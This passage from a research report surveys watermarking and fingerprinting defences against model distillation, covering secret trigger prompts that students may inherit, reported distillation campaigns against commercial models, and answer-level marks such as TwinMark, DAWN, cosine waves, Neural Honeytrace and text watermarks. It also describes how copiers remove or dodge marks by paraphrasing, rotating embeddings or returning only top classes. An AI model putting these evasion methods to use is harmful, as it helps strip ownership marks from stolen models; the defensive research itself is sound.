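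A student model can learn a trigger from the teacher's text when the copier's queries contain that trigger. In Sumit and colleagues' tests with 150 triggered prompts, the small Qwen student refused 62 per cent of requests ending with the secret string after training on the teacher's text alone, and 95 per cent when it was also trained on the teacher's probabilities. These students were trained on examples of the secret behaviour, which an owner cannot normally count on.

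There is little direct evidence about secret prompts. Sun and colleagues used small models and few replies, while De Muri and colleagues tested a broad behaviour instead of a fixed reply. Mansurov and colleagues found partial inheritance (see the coverage argument), but they also used token probabilities. A large student trained on millions of replies could behave differently, particularly if it shares a base model with its teacher. In the subliminal-learning experiments, a shared base model helped traits pass through unrelated data.

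Given the image results, it is reasonable to expect that ordinary secret prompts will usually disappear in distillation, since students in both fields lose triggers that their queries miss. The results are also a reason to try simulating distillation while planting a prompt. But they can't be used to set a survival rate for language models, because most image students started from random weights and received one answer per picture, while language-model students usually start from a pretrained model and learn from long replies. Text also has no obvious equivalent of an image margin of a few colour levels.

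### Reported copying of commercial models

The difference between the two tests matters because of commercial copying. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its language model, Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September 2026.

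A joint September advisory from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describes how Chinese companies accessed the models they distilled. It names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they extracted billions of tokens. They allegedly used the American companies' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and premium subscriptions shared among developers. They also sought the models' written reasoning. These routes give access to a model's replies but not its weights, so the resulting models would resemble Sun and colleagues' student models more than fine-tuned copies.

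A copier does not always have to send the queries itself. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than direct access. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. It also describes laboratories buying transcripts from resellers and secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude.

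It has not been established whether secret prompts played any part in these accusations. Anthropic's February figures cover accounts and exchanges, and the agencies' summary describes companies, routes and volumes. Such records can show that someone collected a model's replies, but linking those replies to a particular student model takes further evidence. Xu and colleagues treat this as separate from identifying a fine-tuned copy, and methods such as *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) address it by adding a statistical mark to ordinary replies.

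Secret prompts could still expose a service that silently forwards its customers' requests to another company's model. If that model gives a fixed reply to a secret prompt, its owner could send the prompt through the service and get the same reply back. If the service also kept the exchange as training data, the secret prompt would enter the query set used to train its copy. However, 60 triggered prompts had little effect in Sumit and colleagues' Qwen tests, so an owner might have to send many.

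## The case for marking ordinary answers instead of secret inputs

Because a student learns only from the answers the copier collects, some researchers conclude that the owner should put the mark directly in those answers. Entangling and rehearsal also change ordinary answers, but the student still has to turn those changes into the right response to a secret input. The student learns to reproduce a mark in the answers themselves as part of its training, so a closer imitation should carry more of the mark.

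### Marks follow the output that the student copies

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* tests this reasoning with TwinMark, a method that writes the same 64 secret bits into both the network's embedding and its logits. The embedding is a list of internal feature values that some services return. The logits are the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities.

To read the first mark, the owner scales the embedding of each of $L$ fixed images to length 1, giving $u(x)$, and computes

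$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{x}u(x)\,u(x)^{\top},\qquad s_k=\mathrm{tr}(W_k\Sigma)$$

The secret key determines the matrix $W_k$, and the sign of $s_k$ gives bit $k$. If there are two features and $W_k$ is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, $s_k$ is the average of $u_1^2-u_2^2$. An embedding of $(0.8,\,0.6)$ contributes 0.28, which pushes the bit towards 1. During training, the owner adjusts the network until each score has the sign that gives the intended bit.

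For the second mark, the service adds a small pattern to the logits that depends on the predicted class. The owner reads it by averaging a suspect model's logits over many images of each class, which largely cancels the differences between individual images.

The experiment used CIFAR-100 and ten different keys. Some students copied the embedding and others copied the probabilities.

| Mark | Detected in students that copied embeddings | Detected in students that copied probabilities |
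|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Logits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Every student started with the same random weights as its teacher, yet no student picked up either mark through an output it did not copy. The matching marks had bit error rates of 3 and 11 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The matching mark also transferred to 39 of 40 students with other architectures. TwinMark lowered the owner's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

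### Wrong answers that the owner remembers

*DAWN* turns some of the copier's own queries into a trigger set. The service computes a keyed hash of each query, a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key. If the first half of the hash is below a threshold, the service returns a wrong answer by shuffling the top probabilities in an order set by the second half. The owner records which client received which wrong answers. A copier who trains on them teaches the student the triggers, and matches between the student's answers and the owner's records also identify the account that collected them.

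The same picture always gets the same answer, whichever account sends it. A copier might still expose a false answer by sending slightly altered versions of the picture. The service can prevent this by hashing a coarse summary of the model's internal features instead of the pixels.

The owner needs to give only a few wrong answers. For a CIFAR-10 model with a million clients, meeting the paper's very strict confidence target takes 109 triggers per copier, or about one wrong answer in 900 if the copier sends 100,000 queries. In tests of two extraction attacks on six models, the students repeated 71 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers. These triggers are isolated exceptions, but a large student network can memorise them because they are in its training data.

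The coverage problem returns if the copier extracts a second student from the first. Nothing trains the first student to give wrong answers to new queries, so the triggers don't reach the second. Only 3 to 18 per cent of the triggers survived. When the copier had plenty of real photographs, the second student was at most about 4 percentage points less accurate than the first. The rehearsed T2S mark, by contrast, passed almost intact to a second student.

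### A wave in the probabilities

Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking against Ensemble Distillation*, mark every answer slightly instead of changing a few completely. The secret key consists of a target class, a frequency $f_w$ and a random direction $v$. The service projects each input onto that direction to get a number, $p(x)=v^{\top}x$. If the model gives the target class a probability of $q$, the service returns

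$$\hat q=\frac{q+\varepsilon\,\big(1+\cos(f_w\,p(x))\big)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

and adjusts the other classes so that the total remains 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a probability of 70 per cent becomes anything from 64 to 73 per cent, depending on the projection. The owner also trains the model with these adjusted outputs, which limits the loss of accuracy.

To test a suspect model, the owner plots the model's target-class probabilities against $p(x)$ and looks for a peak at the secret frequency. About 100 answers were enough to test a student model distilled from one teacher.

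A simple case shows why better imitation preserves the wave. The strength of a frequency, $P$, is half the reduction in squared error from fitting a wave to the student's probabilities instead of a constant. Let $V$ be the squared error of the best constant, and $E$ the squared difference between the student's answers and the owner's. If the owner's answers follow the wave exactly, that wave fits the student's answers with an error of $E$, so

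$$P\ge\tfrac{1}{2}(V-E)$$

A copier may also average the answers of several models, only one of which carries the mark. If there are eight models, the seven unmarked ones will usually outvote the marked model's wrong label. Averaging them shrinks the wave to an eighth of its height but doesn't change its frequency, and the owner could find it with about 1,000 answers. The wave distinguished students from other models much better than DAWN with four or eight teachers, and about equally well with one or two. The general proof for ensembles adds squared errors as if they were distances, which is not always valid, so the experiments are better evidence.

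In a later test on CIFAR-100, *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* detected the cosine mark in nine of ten teachers but in none of their students. Those students trained on true labels as well as their teachers' outputs, which could weaken the wave, but the longer version of the cosine paper (2022) found the mark still easy to identify under a similar combination on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the dataset or the training settings.

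### Answers that lean towards the trigger

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, keep secret triggers but let the service spread their influence over ordinary queries. The triggers combine images from two classes, as in MEA-Defender, and the model needs no retraining. For each query, the service compares the model's last-layer features with those of the triggers and calculates a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. It then mixes the original logits with typical logits for the trigger's target class:

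$$l_{\text{mix}}=(1-s^{\alpha})\,l_{\text{original}}+s^{\alpha}\,l_{\text{target}}$$

With $\alpha=2$, a query with a similarity of 0.5 gets a quarter of its logits from the target class. A student can learn this relationship from partly similar queries and extrapolate it to the triggers, which the copier never sends. The service also switches some answers to the target class outright, more often as similarity rises, so that hard labels contain the pattern too.

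The researchers ran ten extraction attacks, including several designed to evade watermarks. The table gives the average and lowest percentage of triggers that survived on CIFAR-10 and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, lowest | CUB-200, average | CUB-200, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 43.78 | 6.45 | 40.86 | 0.24 |
| Entangled | 21.03 | 2.10 | 25.56 | 1.60 |
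| MEA-Defender | 41.70 | 11.60 | 53.52 | 4.00 |
| Neural Honeytrace | 58.60 | 36.60 | 44.12 | 25.60 |

Its main advantage is in the worst case. DAWN's lowest scores came from an attack that averages the answers to several altered copies of each query. DAWN's average scores may be low partly because the copier in the comparison was assumed to send only half of all queries.

Neural Honeytrace appears to change answers most on unfamiliar images. The protected CIFAR-10 model was 91.37 per cent accurate on its own test images. But when a copier queried the bird classifier with general photographs, the resulting copy was 42.61 per cent accurate, compared with about 74 per cent under the other methods. An honest customer with unusual images might also get poor answers. When the copier instead queried the CIFAR-10 model with the kind of images it was built to classify, average watermark survival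 fell from 58.60 to 29.18 per cent.

### A bias in word choice

Language models leave more room for a mark because several next words are often acceptable. In the "green list" method, the service uses a secret key and the previous few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, and raises the scores of the selected tokens. The list changes with the context, so no token is favoured everywhere. The owner can recompute the lists and count how many of a text's tokens are on them.

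A student model trained on watermarked text learns a weak form of the watermark's bias. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students could learn several text watermarks from a teacher's probabilities or from its sampled text, though watermarks that distorted the text less were harder to learn. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues studied cases where the student's maker does not intend to learn the watermark. They call watermarked text "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in models trained on it.

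An owner who collects enough text can detect a very small bias. Suppose a student chooses green tokens 25.5 per cent of the time instead of 25. Chance variation hides the difference in 1,000 tokens, but in 600,000 the excess is about nine times the typical chance variation.

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, varying the share of the text that was marked. The table gives the smallest share they tested that produced a p-value below 0.00001.

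| Owner's access to the student | With a record of the copier's exchanges | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Full token scores | 1% | 5% |
| Generated text only | 1% | 10% |

The coverage argument applies here too, because lists for different contexts are unrelated and the student learns a preference only for contexts in its training text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 one-token contexts but about a billion two-token contexts, most of which will never appear in that text. When all the training text was marked, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with one-token contexts, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four.

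The test can also give false positives if the owner counts green words that a model merely repeats from the prompt. When Sander and colleagues included these repetitions, the average p-value for models not trained on marked text was below $10^{-30}$. Excluding the repetitions fixed the problem. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a related selection bias, in which a model not trained on marked text predicts too many green words because its language resembles that of the model that wrote the text.

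### Newer text marks and where they fade

Green lists change the model's word probabilities. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the random numbers that the service uses to choose each token with numbers computed from the key and the recent context. Each candidate token $v$ with probability $p_v$ gets a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the service picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$. If "big" has probability 0.6 and number 0.5, its score is 0.31. If "large" has probability 0.4 and number 0.7, its score is 0.41, so the service writes "large".

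Each token still appears with its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. But under a single key, the same short context always favours the same tokens, and a student model can learn that pattern. *TextSeal* alternates between two keys to keep replies varied. Reviewers noticed no difference in quality across 6,000 comparisons in five languages. The mark is weak when the model is nearly certain of the next token, because the random numbers have little effect on the choice.

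Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for students. They calculate how training on the suspect's text would change the weights of a small unmarked model. They then remove the directions of change that text from other unmarked models also produces, and compare what remains with the effect of the teacher's text under the real key and under many unused decoy keys. With $M$ decoys, the p-value is

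$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{M+1}$$

If the real key beats 999 decoys, $p$ is 0.001. The researchers tested 1,200 students trained on mathematical reasoning, allowing one false alarm in a thousand. The new test detected 79 per cent of students when the mark used one-token contexts and 45 per cent when it used three. The older token-counting test detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively.

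Detection survived compression, pruning and further reinforcement learning. Additional training on unmarked text weakened detection when the owner could see only the student's replies, but the mark remained detectable in the weights. The older test also lost most of its power when the teacher sampled at a low temperature, which makes it choose the most likely tokens more often.

Companies already use such marks. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. The copying that Anthropic reported in February happened before then.

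### Objections

The first objection is that every customer receives altered answers. DAWN cannot distinguish copiers from honest clients, so both receive wrong answers at the same rate. Even one wrong answer in 900 could be unacceptable in medicine. Marks placed in the lower probabilities, such as TOPMark, and text marks that preserve token probabilities largely avoid this problem.

Copiers may also paraphrase a model's answers before training on them. *Asking Back* (2026) notes that this can remove marks in word choice while keeping the knowledge, and proposes marking the model's conversational behaviour instead. Student models inherited this mark with 88.9 per cent fidelity relative to the teacher in the Gemma family and 45.2 per cent in the Qwen family.

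The remaining difficulties depend on where the mark is and what the suspect service returns.

| Mark | What the suspect must return | Where the owner adds the mark |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN | Top class | At serving time |
| Cosine | Probabilities | At serving time, with matching training |
| Neural Honeytrace | Top class | At serving time |
| TwinMark, logits | All logits or probabilities | At serving time, with matching training |
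| TwinMark, embedding | Embedding | In the weights |
| Text marks by Sander and colleagues | Text | At serving time |

A copier can hide the cosine mark and both TwinMark marks by returning only the top class. If the copier's service returns embeddings, it can rotate them first. Rotation keeps the distances between embeddings the same, but it made TwinMark's bits unreadable in all ten models tested.

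Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the code that adds a serving-time mark. TwinMark's embedding mark is in the weights instead, and it survived ten passes of fine-tuning in all ten stolen models. For language models, *MarkTune* (2025) trains the weights to produce marked text. A student model with the same design as its teacher inherited much of that mark when trained on the teacher's token scores, but the experiment did not test smaller students.

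### What secret inputs still do better

A trigger set works even when the model's owner does not control the service. An owner who sells or publishes the weights cannot alter the model's later answers, but can still test whether a product contains the model. Customers are unlikely to send a trigger by accident, and adding a few triggers often reduces accuracy only slightly.

A trigger-set test also needs much less data. A few dozen triggers with random labels can be enough for a classifier, which has to return only its top class, and a few secret prompts can be enough for a language model. The text test by Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens when only the suspect model's replies were available. The test by Chang and colleagues needs teacher text under as many as 1,000 keys, and all of that text must be on the subject that the copier is thought to have targeted.

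An owner worried about both kinds of theft could plant a trigger set in the weights and also mark the answers at serving time. TwinMark's two marks survived about as well together as separately, but neither was a trigger set, so combining a trigger set with marked answers would need its own test.
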